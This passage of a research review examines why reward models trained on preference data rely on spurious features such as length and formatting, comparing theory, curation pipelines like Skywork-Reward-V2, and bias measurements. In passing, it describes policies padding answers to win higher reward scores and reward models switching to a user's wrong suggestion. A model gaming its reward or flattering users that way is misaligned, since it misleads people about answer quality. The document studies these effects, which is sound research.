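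The formula does not include the number of pairs. Its three quantities all describe the source of the data, so Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Selective Tie Learning* that more comparisons from the same source do not remove the reliance.

Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero whenever either channel is present, meaning that it is zero only if the two terms cancel exactly. They treat exact cancellation as a special case, but it includes an important kind of data. Suppose that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on quality, and that the features capture quality in full. If longer answers tend to be better, preferred answers will also tend to be longer. In the small-difference setting, m_L then equals c × m_Q, and the weight on length is zero. This agrees with the convergence theorem, because a true reward that ignores length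 leads to a fitted reward that ignores it too. Correct labels and a correlation between quality and a spurious feature are therefore not enough to produce lasting reliance on that feature.

Lasting reliance does appear when the model sees quality imperfectly. Suppose that the true difference in quality has a standard deviation of 1, but the model reads it with an independent error of the same size. Length, also with a standard deviation of 1, has a correlation of 0.8 with true quality. If all three are normally distributed, the best estimate of true quality is

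0.26 × (quality as the model reads it) + 0.59 × length.

Even if every label is correct, length gets more than twice the weight of the direct evidence, because length helps predict the part of quality that the model misreads. Without this reading error, the direct evidence would get a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0. More labels cannot remove the error, because it is in the features rather than the labels. Such errors are likely in practice, because a model can count words more easily than it can check a proof.

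Developers often penalise large weights to prevent overfitting, which can also make a reward model rely on length, because the penalty spreads weight across correlated features. In a linear regression where quality is fully visible and has a correlation of 0.8 with length, a penalty of 0.1 raises the weight on length from 0 to 0.14 and lowers the weight on quality from 1 to 0.81. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where a larger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. Choosing the penalty by its performance on data from the same source as the training data can therefore leave some of that reliance in place.

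Training may also stop too early. The first step of DPO moves the weight on length in proportion to m_L, regardless of why preferred responses are longer. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, labels depended only on visible causal features. The spurious weights rose early in training and then gradually fell, but after 15,000 steps they were still above the value the theory predicts.

These conditions seem common in real preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that reward models typically rely on several spurious features that correlate with each other and carry some information about quality. For example, agreement with the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of which response people prefer.

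### Error that remains with unlimited data

Reliance on length causes no extra error as long as length predicts quality in use as well as it did in training. Moya and colleagues therefore divide the shortfall in performance after deployment into two parts:

shortfall = shift term + estimation term.

The estimation term exists because the developer has only a finite number of pairs, n. The paper's bound on this term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, apart from a small remainder caused by the penalty on large weights. The shift term is the gap between the weights that would be best in deployment and the weights that unlimited training data would produce, so it doesn't depend on n.

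Suppose length has a weight of 0.5 and β is 1. In training, preferred responses are longer by 0.4 on average, but in deployment the better responses are shorter by 0.4. The better response's average score advantage is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 lower in deployment than in training, however precisely the developer has estimated the weight.

Labelling bias can cause harm without such a shift. If labellers favour length, the reward model will misrank close pairs even when they look exactly like the training pairs. If the labels are correct and length merely correlates with quality, errors arise when the correlation changes. Using a reward model can itself change the correlation, because a policy that gets higher scores for longer answers can add words without adding anything useful. Moya and colleagues make the related point that when a policy always chooses the highest-scoring response, a small spurious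 weight can change which response it chooses.

### From 2,000 to 128,000 pairs

Moya and colleagues used synthetic examples to test how more data affects a small neural network. Each example had a hidden quality value, ten causal features that reflected it with noise, ten spurious features that correlated with it, and one extra shortcut feature. A second, fixed network mixed the features together, so the network being trained did not receive them as separate inputs. A Bradley–Terry model generated the labels.

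They trained the network on seven dataset sizes, doubling from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, with five runs at each size. They then tested it on 30,000 pairs in which the spurious features pointed in the opposite direction. Accuracy stayed near 25% at every size, below the 50% expected from guessing. When they replaced a quarter of the training pairs with pairs of equally good responses, labeled at random, accuracy rose to about 70%.

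The test was severe, though. The published settings suggest that the shortcut changed by 6 units for each unit of quality, with noise of only 0.15, while each causal feature had noise of 1.0. Before the scrambling, the shortcut therefore measured quality about 12 times as precisely as the average of all ten causal features, and it would have pointed to the worse response in fewer than 1% of training pairs. The network could fit nearly all the pairs with the shortcut alone, and adding pairs gave it hardly any counterexamples. The experiment confirms that a neural network can plateau, but it doesn't show how high the plateau would be with a spurious feature as unreliable as length.

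A simulation with linear models gave a similar result. As the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 pairs, accuracy on data like the training data rose slightly, while accuracy on data with the spurious features reversed levelled off just below 50%.

The experiment with a language model was more realistic but much smaller. Moya and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about 1 billion parameters, to choose the better of two hotels from written descriptions. The right choice depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. Street number, building age and lobby size did not matter, but in training they correlated almost perfectly with the right choice. The model was 92% accurate on pairs like those in training, 74% when the correlation was absent and 64% when it was reversed.

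The language model was still 64% accurate when every spurious clue was reversed, so it had learned a good deal about the real features, unlike the small network. But Moya and colleagues used 5,000 ordinary preference pairs for all of these results, so their claim that more data alone would not help a language model rests on the theory and the smaller experiments.

### How far the argument reaches

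The argument holds only if every added pair comes from the same source. If careful judges supply some of the labels, the limit changes. In the earlier example, careful judges choose the shorter answer 55% of the time and biased labellers choose it 42.6% of the time. Most of the combined labels favour the shorter answer once careful judges supply about 60% of them. Collecting ten times as many labels from both groups would not change the careful judges' share, so the limit would stay the same.

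The fixed features are a more serious restriction. In a log-linear model, training can change only the weights, so more data cannot improve features that measure quality poorly. A language model's internal features also change during training, and more pairs may teach it to recognise factual errors or incomplete answers more reliably. It would then measure quality more accurately and gain less from relying on length. This could explain why Wang and colleagues' reward models kept improving on tests that contrast sound answers with polished but faulty ones. However, if labellers really do prefer longer answers, better features would not remove that bias, because length would still be the best predictor of that preference.

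The assumption that score differences are small mainly affects the numerical results. Replacing the logistic curve with a straight line changes the predicted probability by less than 0.02 when the score difference is below 1, and by less than 0.12 when it is below 2. Pairs on which 90% of labellers agree have a difference of about 2.2. Moya and colleagues found in experiments with larger differences that the simple formula underestimated the spurious weights, and that correcting for the curve's flattening restored the fit.

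The theorems are about DPO, but they apply directly to a separate reward model that is linear in fixed features, because the DPO loss is the ordinary reward-model loss when β is 1 and the starting weights are zero. Moya and colleagues also simulated this case with five items. A spurious feature always changed together with one of the causal features, so repeating the comparisons could not show which of them mattered, and the spurious weight persisted as the dataset grew. The small network in the test with up to 128,000 pairs also learned a score for each item using the logistic loss, as a reward model does.

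With full language models, the type of reward model affects how well it generalises. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the implicit rewards of language models with ordinary, or explicit, reward models. Although both kinds can use the same language model, data and loss, the implicit ones relied more on superficial features of the wording and often generalised worse, even on data like the training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found a similar gap in a model with 2 billion parameters. DPO's implicit reward did worse than an explicit reward model both when the prompts moved from Reddit posts to news articles and when different models wrote the responses.

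An explicit reward model trained on the hotel data might therefore lose less accuracy than the DPO-trained model did. With more data, it would still converge on its own infinite-data solution, which depends on the preferences in the labels and how well the model can detect quality.

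## The case that selection and labelling quality decide

A biased source of preference data limits how good a reward model can get. Curation, which means checking, filtering or relabelling pairs before training, changes the source and so can change that limit. On this view, how much an added pair improves the reward model depends on how carefully someone checked it.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of the idea. The team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million after curation, and used them to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

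### The Skywork pipeline

The first stage begins with a seed set of 80,000 pairs. For each pair, language models write a short description covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a user would want from the answer, and how to judge the pair. A human annotator corrects the description and decides which response is better, following a written protocol. Annotators must check facts with a search engine, and for programming answers they have an AI system run the code, but they make the final decision themselves. If they can't tell which response is better, the team discards the pair.

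The team uses the human-checked pairs mainly to test the reward model, and trains it on pairs that AI systems have labelled. Each of the eight rounds starts by finding the reward model's mistakes. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the human's choice on a checked pair. If p is 0.5 or less, the team retrieves the eight most similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is four pairs when p is 0.6 and one when p is 0.95. New training data therefore comes mostly from the kinds of comparison the reward model gets wrong.

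Several language models then label the retrieved pairs. The prompt includes similar pairs with their human labels as examples, and the two responses appear in random order. The team combines each model's repeated answers, then combines the results across models. Over eight rounds, this stage produced about 1 million pairs.

Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human labelling over about nine months. Liu and colleagues report 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, which would total around 100,000. They estimate a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, so the human labelling would have cost roughly $10,000 to $70,000.

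The second stage covers tens of millions of pairs and involves no human labelling. None of these pairs came with a human label, because the team had put all the pairs that did into the first stage. One filter keeps a pair if the best reward model from the first stage scores the labelled winner higher, and otherwise sends it to the AI labellers. A stricter filter adds a second reward model, which the team trained only on human-checked pairs. A pair passes if its original label agrees with this second model and with either the AI labellers or the best first-stage model. About 5 million pairs passed the stricter filter without new labelling.

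### What each step added

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the pipeline on an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs. The scores below are averages over public benchmarks for reward models. Each reward model was trained on all the pairs accumulated up to its round.

| Training data | Seed | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated pairs | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
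| Filtered by AI labellers and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus discarded pairs with labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Over eight rounds, the uncurated pairs added 2.2 points, while the pairs filtered with human guidance added 8.0 even though there were fewer of them. The team then added another 12 million uncurated pairs from the second stage, and the resulting reward model did no better than the seed model, so the extra pairs apparently cancelled the 2.2-point gain. With curated pairs, the second stage brought the largest improvement.

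Liu and colleagues also report that an 8 billion parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the curated 16 million, outperformed the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters. They present this as proof that quality matters more than volume. It is weaker evidence than the table, because they list the older model among those trained on the earlier Skywork dataset, and the version of that dataset in their seed set has only 80,000 pairs. The older model may therefore have been trained on fewer pairs than the new one. The 290,000 pairs also came from a pool that had already gone through the whole pipeline, so producing them required the human labelling and the reward models behind the filters.

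Another set of tests covered a single round and changed one component at a time. Filtering by AI labellers alone improved the score by 0.1 points, which the team says may be due to chance. Human curation improved it by 2.3 points over the seed model, and showing the AI labellers similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9. The 0.1-point gain somewhat understates the benefit of AI filtering, which over eight rounds gained about a point more than no filtering but still finished almost 5 points behind the version with human guidance.

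Human labelling helped much less without the protocol. Starting from a seed score of 71.0, the same annotators labelled three different subsets of pairs under three sets of conditions:

- With only the conversation and the two responses in front of them, they raised the score to 71.4.
- With the AI-written descriptions as well, they raised it to 72.1.
- With the full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants, they raised it to 74.2.

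Reward models trained on the three subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the first gain of 0.4 is too small to count as evidence. The last gain of 3.2 is much larger than that difference. A developer who pays people to read two answers and pick one may get little for the money, but the same people produce much better training data when they have time and tools to check the answers.

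### Labels that worked better in reverse

Filtering removed 14 million pairs. For an experimental version of the 8 billion parameter model, the team swapped the preferred and rejected responses in discarded pairs and added them to the 26 million curated ones. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

Reversing labels helps only if more than half of them were wrong. If the discarded labels had been random, the reversed labels would have been random too, and adding them should at best have made no difference. The gain therefore suggests that most of the discarded labels were wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards.

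A human check on a random sample supports this. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and with 92% of those that it reversed, so they agreed with only about 8% of the discarded labels in their original form. If these rates held for the entire collection, the share of original labels that people would endorse is

(26 × 0.86 + 14 × 0.08) / 40 ≈ 0.59.

Random errors alone, even at a rate of 41%, probably do not explain why the uncurated pairs did not help. By the rule for random mistakes given earlier, that rate multiplies the number of labels needed by about 31. Twelve million such pairs would then be worth about 390,000 clean ones, nearly five times the seed set, and should have improved the reward model noticeably. The lack of improvement suggests that many of the errors were systematic, or that the sources followed conflicting conventions about what makes an answer good.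 This is an inference from a rule about repeated labels on one pair, so the numbers are rough.

The benefit of reversing labels depended on the quality of the filter. In the version without human guidance, adding reversed pairs lowered the score by 0.5 points after the first round and raised it by 0.3 after the eighth. When the team used two older reward models to choose which labels to reverse, people agreed with only 57% to 61% of the reversals. A weak filter discards correct and incorrect labels in similar numbers, so reversing them introduces about as many errors as it fixes.

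Part of the gain may also come from the final model imitating the reward models behind the filter. Reversed labels are the output of those models, so the 14 million pairs gave the final model many more examples to imitate. This could raise its score regardless of how many mistakes the original labellers had made. Liu and colleagues describe the improvement as purely empirical and warn that the reversed pairs may include noisy or unrepresentative preferences. They add that not every discarded pair was wrong or useless.

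### Small datasets with careful labels

A developer can also spend the whole budget on a small dataset. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip company Nvidia did this with 10,681 pairs of responses. At least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the response, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed most closely. The labelling company removed annotators whose ratings often conflicted with those of others. The final dataset left out about half of the annotations collected.

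Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between annotators, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For helpfulness, it rose from 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.71 after the team clarified the instructions and removed unreliable annotators, and to 0.79 after the final filtering. Some of that rise is automatic, because dropping ratings that disagree increases agreement. High agreement also doesn't rule out bias, since annotators who all like bullet points will agree with one another.

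The HelpSteer2 ratings show less sign of length bias than those in the original HelpSteer dataset, which had one annotator per response. The correlation between helpfulness and length was 0.20 in HelpSteer and 0.08 in HelpSteer2.

Wang, Dong and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets, using the same 70 billion parameter language model each time. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 on RewardBench, compared with 79.1 for Open Assistant, 73.9 for the much larger HH-RLHF and 66.1 for the original HelpSteer. Labelling quality does not explain the whole difference, because HelpSteer2's responses also came from newer and more varied language models than HelpSteer's. They also credit their training method, in which the reward model predicts five ratings, including verbosity, instead of a single preference. Predicting verbosity separately makes the model less likely to treat length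 as part of helpfulness.

HelpSteer2 did less well in a broader test. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of nearly 40 public datasets and averaged its scores over seven benchmarks. HelpSteer2, with its ten thousand careful labels, scored 63.6, while UltraFeedback, a larger dataset labelled by GPT-4, scored 68.8. The setup differed from Nvidia's, and Liu and colleagues used preferences instead of ratings. Coverage probably mattered too, since several of the benchmarks test programming and Nvidia had removed programming prompts because its annotators lacked the expertise to judge them.

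The next version, HelpSteer3, scored 68.2 in the same comparison. According to *RightDiff* (2026), it covers scientific, technical and multilingual tasks, and professional annotators wrote an explanation for each preference. All the datasets pooled together had more pairs and wider coverage but scored 68.9, below the 69.4 of the best single dataset in the collection, a mixture from the Allen Institute for AI. Liu and colleagues mention a possible reason, though they did not study it in depth. When they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, the reward models tended to rely on spurious features such as text format.

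Shen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024 with older models of up to 7 billion parameters. On their benchmark, training on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. At every dataset size they tried, UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. These results are stronger evidence for the importance of relevance than of careful labelling, because ten times as many pairs from another dataset did not make up for a poor match to the task.

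Another experiment tested whether pairs with clearly different responses improve a reward model more than pairs with similar ones. With the number of pairs held constant, choosing dissimilar responses often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference for models with a billion or more. A rule for selecting data that works for a small model may therefore not help a larger one.

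### Letting a small clean set choose

Checking every pair by hand is expensive, so recent work tries to use a few trusted labels to guide the use of many doubtful ones. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* gives each training pair a weight, which starts at 1. After a stretch of training, an algorithm calculates how the loss on a small trusted set would change if each pair counted slightly more or less, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Training then continues with the new weights.

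One experiment started with 45,000 pairs labelled by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website and added 110,000 pairs labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When all pairs had equal weight in training, the combined set did no better on expert-level prompts than the human-labelled pairs alone. With learned weights, the combined set gave the best result of all, so the value of the added pairs depended on how they were weighted. These experiments mostly used a language model with half a billion parameters, although weights learned at that size also improved reward models with up to 7 billion.

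The weights helped even more when the trusted set came from a different field. This set had 6,796 pairs, with labels from qualified annotators or answer keys. A reward model trained on 155,000 Arena votes had a loss of 0.663 on science, mathematics and programming pairs, only slightly better than the 0.693 expected from guessing. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557.

In experiments with several budgets of trusted pairs, the best option tested was always to reserve 250 for setting the weights and train on the rest. A few hundred trusted pairs can apparently help more when used to judge which of the other pairs to trust than when added to the training data.

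A theorem in the same work connects this to the limit described in the previous section. It applies to a linear model in which half of the labels are correct and the other half contain an error of size δ, whose sign follows an irrelevant feature. With unlimited data, ordinary training gives that feature a weight of δ/√(2π), or about 0.2 when δ is 0.5. If the developer instead trains on the subset of pairs that produces the lowest loss on a clean set, the model's error tends to zero as the source grows, even if the clean set has only four examples. More data helps here because a larger source contains more correct labels to choose from.

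The theorem assumes a search through every possible subset of a given size, which is not feasible with real data. It also assumes that the clean set is free of the bias. If the people who labelled the clean set also favour long answers, the procedure will choose the pairs that best teach a preference for length.

Selection can begin before anyone has labelled the pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses a statistical criterion to choose which prompts and responses to compare. In one test, it picked 175 of 1,000 prompts about film reviews. The policy trained on them got more reward than policies trained on pairs chosen by other rules, when each had moved the same distance from its starting point. The policy was GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, and it was trained by direct preference optimisation, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models.

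### How a filter can preserve a bias

The filters in these pipelines often depend on a reward model, which may itself be biased. The earlier reward model, which gives quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5, misranks about 15% of pairs when differences in quality and length are independent. If every label in a new dataset is correct, a filter that keeps only the labels that agree with this model will discard that 15%, which are the pairs that could have corrected its preference for length. If the developer reverses those labels instead of discarding them, about 15% of the labels in the dataset will be wrong, and unlimited training on it will reproduce the original reward model's ranking.

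Filters based on the size of the score difference carry a similar risk. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to score the same data, and kept the pairs with the largest differences between the two scores. They argue that when the scores are close, a single label is weak evidence of how often people would prefer each response, so these pairs add mostly noise. Consistent with this, GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the original labels in the fifth of the data with the largest differences, but with fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest.

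They then trained new reward models on the filtered data, used them to train policies, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. For a policy built on Llama-2-7B, the win rate rose from 80.1% with a reward model trained on all the pairs to 89.8% with one trained on the top 60%. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 64.3% with all the pairs to 75.0% with the top half. The results with filtering are the best among several filter settings, so they are somewhat optimistic. The reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changed.

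But length can also produce a large score difference. With the weights of 1 and 0.5 above, keeping the half of the pairs with the largest score differences would reduce the share in which the better answer is shorter from 50% to about 29%. A reward model learns from those pairs to distinguish quality from length. Lin and colleagues tested for sycophancy and some other biases. Their results fluctuated with the amount of filtering but were generally no worse than without it. They did not report a test for length.

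Selection can even introduce a bias that was not in the data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* examined methods that score each pair by its estimated effect on a trusted set and keep only the highest-scoring pairs. In the full set of Arena votes, people preferred the shorter response in 40% of pairs. In the 10% of pairs that a method called TracIn ranked highest, the share was 81%, and a reward model trained on them had a loss of 1.74, far worse than guessing. When the method kept 90% of the pairs, the share was 42% and the loss was 0.64. The comparison shows how far a selection rule can distort a feature it was not designed to select for, though it does not prove that the change in length caused the higher loss.

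The Skywork pipeline has some protection against these problems. It searches for pairs its reward model gets wrong, sends many disagreements to AI labellers guided by human-labelled examples, and uses a second reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. Its 8 billion parameter model did far better than earlier ones on test pairs where the worse answer has the more attractive style, which would be unlikely if the filters had mainly reinforced a preference for style. A bias shared by the annotators would still get through every stage, because their labels guide the AI labellers, train the second reward model and are used to test it. The team also prioritised objective pairs with little controversy and discarded those its annotators could not decide, so its evidence is weakest on matters of taste.

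Skywork AI ran all of these comparisons itself and has an interest in showing that its method works. Benchmark questions in the training data could have inflated the scores, although the team searched for overlapping text and removed it. One of the seven benchmarks also takes its labels from GPT-4's ratings, and GPT-4o was among the AI labellers, so a reward model could score well there by learning to match the ratings of OpenAI's models. This overlap cannot explain all of the improvement, because on a benchmark with verifiable answers the score rose from 62.5 for the previous Skywork model of the same size to 83.4. An independent team could test the result further by repeating the comparison of curated and uncurated pairs with its own annotators.

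### Why unfiltered votes helped in one experiment and not in another

In the WorldPM experiment, millions of unfiltered forum votes improved reward models on several kinds of test, but Skywork's 12 million unfiltered pairs did not. The experiments differed in at least three ways that could explain this apparent contradiction. Neither team varied these one at a time, so the explanations below are inferences.

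WorldPM's labels came from people voting on a single site with fairly strict quality control, while Skywork's second-stage pairs came from dozens of collections with different conventions. Those pairs had no original human labels and mostly contained text written by language models. Even within Skywork's uncurated data, the small gain appeared in the first stage, which included all the pairs with human labels. WorldPM's comparison of forums also suggests that the source matters. Filtering helped the Quora votes far more than the StackExchange votes, so it seems to matter most when the source is poor.

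Skywork and WorldPM also started from different points. Skywork's baseline had already learned from 80,000 selected pairs, so it had already made the easiest improvements. WorldPM tracked its reward models from the start of their preference training, when almost any reasonable signal helps, and the benefit of its votes shrank after further training on a large preference dataset. Model size may also explain part of the difference, since WorldPM's clearest gains on questions with checkable answers came from its largest model, while Skywork's reward models have at most 8 billion parameters.

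Finally, the two teams measured different things. WorldPM reported the loss on separate groups of tests, so flat results on subjective tests did not hide gains elsewhere. Skywork reported average scores over benchmarks that mix question types, where a loss on one type can cancel a gain on another. Liu and colleagues say their flat curve partly matches concurrent work that found scaling only for objective preferences.

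The label source is probably the most important of the three differences, because Skywork's curated pairs raised the score while its uncurated pairs produced no gain with the same kind of model on the same benchmarks. This could be checked by training one copy of a language model on WorldPM's votes and another on Skywork's uncurated pairs, then scoring both on the same tests.

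## How strongly a reward model picks up a bias in its data

The bias in preference data is often slight. In the 2,500 training pairs that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined, labellers chose the response with technical jargon 54.4% of the time when the other response had none. When only one response used list formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model trained on such data could reproduce the bias, exaggerate it or pick up only part of it. Researchers have measured this by adding a known bias to training data, and by testing reward models trained on ordinary data.

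### Adding a known bias

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every pair that contained the format under study, either lists or bold text. They then added a few pairs of responses that were identical except that one had the format, and always labelled that one as preferred. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on this mixture and tested it on 200 pairs of the same kind. A reward model with no preference for the format would pick the formatted response half the time.

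| Biased pairs added | None | 0.14% | 0.35% | 0.70% | 1.40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the version with a list | 51.0% | 71.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% | 79.5% |
| Chose the version with bold text | 57.5% | 61.0% | 66.0% | 88.0% | – |

Adding 0.7%, or about 500 pairs, raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%, and most of that increase came from the first 100 pairs. With 200 test pairs, chance moves each figure by about 3 points either way. The first jump is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the differences between the later figures for lists.

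The bias was stronger than the percentages suggest. Because Zhang and colleagues had deleted all other pairs with lists, the added pairs were the only direct evidence about lists in the data, and the list won in every one of them. A reward model that fitted those labels perfectly would choose the list in all 200 test pairs. The trained model chose it in fewer than 80%, so it learned only part of the bias in its labels. The relevant measure is how often the labels favour a feature among the pairs that differ in it, and this share can be very high even when such pairs are rare. The figure of 0.7% may also be too low. In a later experiment, deleting pairs with either format removed 57% of the data, so if the count of 71,600 comes from before the deletion, the true share could be more than twice as large.

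The test also measures how often the reward model prefers a list, but not by how much, so a small bias can look like a large one. If a list adds 0.1 to a response's score, the response with the list wins every test pair, because the two responses are otherwise identical. But in ordinary pairs where only the worse response has a list, the same bonus reverses the order in only about 8% of cases, if quality differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

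Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, ran an experiment on mathematics problems in which every pair had a correct preferred answer and an incorrect rejected one. They used GPT-4o to add one of two biases to a chosen share of the training pairs. For the format bias, it rewrote the correct answer in a more verbal style and the incorrect one in a more formal style. For the verbosity bias, it appended a rephrased copy of the correct answer to the original, which made it longer without adding information. All the labels were still correct, so a model could fit the altered pairs using either the correctness of the answers or their style or length.

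Researchers compared an ordinary reward model with a generative judge, a language model that reads both answers, writes out its reasons and names the better answer. They also trained a version of the judge that gave no reasons. They tested the models on an unmodified test set and on one with the bias reversed, where the incorrect answers had the style that the correct ones had in training. When every training pair was biased, all the models were more than 99% accurate on the training data.

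When the training data was biased, the judge that wrote out its reasons did better than the ordinary reward model. It also did clearly better on the reversed test than the version without reasons once more than 20% of the training pairs had the format bias, or more than 33% had the verbosity bias. The two versions did about equally well on the unmodified test, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the difference.

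Ye and colleagues suggest that learning to write reasons makes a model depend less on the bias, because the text of a good reason is less biased than the label alone. They also note that an ordinary reward model has a new final layer that starts from random values, while the judge keeps more of what it learned before preference training. They offer both explanations as motivation and have not proved them.

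A bias in well under 1% of the pairs changed the results in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, while the two judges in Ye and colleagues' experiment diverged only when a fifth or a third of the pairs were biased. The difference probably comes from the designs. Format was the only thing that could explain the labels in the pairs Zhang and colleagues added, and nothing else in their test pairs could outweigh it. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, correctness could explain every training label, and the preference for a style had to outweigh a wrong answer on the reversed test.

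Training a policy with a reward model can make a small bias in the reward model more visible. Zhang and colleagues found that policies trained with their reward models produced more bold text and lists than before, even when the reward model's own training data contained neither. The increase was larger when the policy repeatedly generated new answers for the reward model to score. After one such round with 20,000 prompts, a policy was about as biased as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single pass, and further rounds made it more biased. Repeated rounds of generating and scoring therefore increased the bias more than additional prompts did.

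### Measuring biases that were already there

When Zhang and colleagues left the lists and bold text in the UltraFeedback data, the reward model scored the version with a list higher in 92.5% of test pairs and the version with bold text higher in 89.0%. This ordinary data produced a stronger preference than any of the added pairs did.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applies a similar test to five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which here means making many general claims instead of a few specific ones. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 responses to exaggerate it, then rewrote those versions to remove it. The test compares the two rewrites because comparing a rewrite with the original would mix the effect of the feature with the effect of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion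 parameters and were all trained on the same set of about 80,000 preference pairs.

The paper reports two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the exaggerated version. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose different versions:

skew = (pairs where the model prefers the exaggerated version) / (all pairs)

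miscalibration = (pairs where the model and the majority disagree) / (all pairs).

A reward model can strongly favor a feature without being wrong, because people may favor it too. Models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people also usually preferred it, and the reward models' miscalibration on structure was only about 15%. Matching people's overall skew doesn't guarantee agreement on individual pairs. If a reward model and the human majority each choose the exaggerated version in half of the pairs, but do so independently, they disagree on about half of the pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs.

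Average miscalibration was 39.4%, and it exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. Some of that disagreement is noise, because the majority vote of three people is unreliable when the two versions are nearly equal. But noise alone would not push disagreement above 50%, so for jargon and vagueness the reward models tended to prefer the version that people rejected.

The paper also correlates the difference in each feature between the two versions with which version was chosen. Averaged over the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the version with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were clearly more likely to choose it (+0.36).

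The two correlations do not establish that the reward models amplified the bias in their training labels. Both come from the rewritten pairs, whose judges did not label the training data. The training labels favoured jargon more than these judges did, so the reward models may have learned their bias toward jargon from the labels.

Skew also makes a modest lean look large, because it counts how often the version with the list scores higher, regardless of the size of the difference. Suppose a reward model learns exactly the lean towards lists in its training labels. A 65.5% preference corresponds to a score bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. If the other differences between two rewritten versions move their relative score by about 0.5 in either direction, the version with the list scores higher in 90% of pairs, close to the measured 89.5%. The 0.5 is an assumption, so the match may be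 a coincidence, but the example shows that a reward model can have a skew of 90% without exaggerating a 65.5% lean in its labels.

Vagueness gives better evidence that reward models exaggerate a bias in their data. It was related to the training labels in about the same way as to the new judges' choices, yet the reward models chose the vague version far more often than people did. The labels therefore do not seem to explain the preference. Vague answers that touch on many topics may resemble thorough ones, and a reward model trained on 80,000 pairs may not have learned to tell them apart.

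### Agreement with wrong suggestions

Larger and more carefully curated training sets have not eliminated these problems. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose training set contained 26 million curated pairs. To measure sycophancy, they added a user's suggested answer to questions from four question sets on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

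A question stayed in a reward model's test set only if the model gave the correct answer its highest score when the prompt contained no suggestion from the user. Agreeing with the user may be reasonable when a model cannot identify the correct answer unaided, but if it ranked the correct answer first and then switches to the user's wrong answer, the suggestion caused the mistake.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
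|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa, an older and smaller model | 63.3% | 60.2% |

All five models often switched to a wrong answer because the user had suggested it. The Allen Institute's model clearly deferred to the user, nearly always favoring a correct suggestion and favoring a wrong one more than half the time. Without a suggestion, the DeBERTa model ranked the correct answer first on every question in its test set, but it did so only 60.2% of the time when the user suggested that answer. Any suggestion seems to have disrupted its scores, so its 63.3% reflects instability as well as deference.

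The filter makes each rate more meaningful, but it makes the comparison between models less exact because every model had its own set of questions. A weak model's set also includes some questions it answered correctly by luck.

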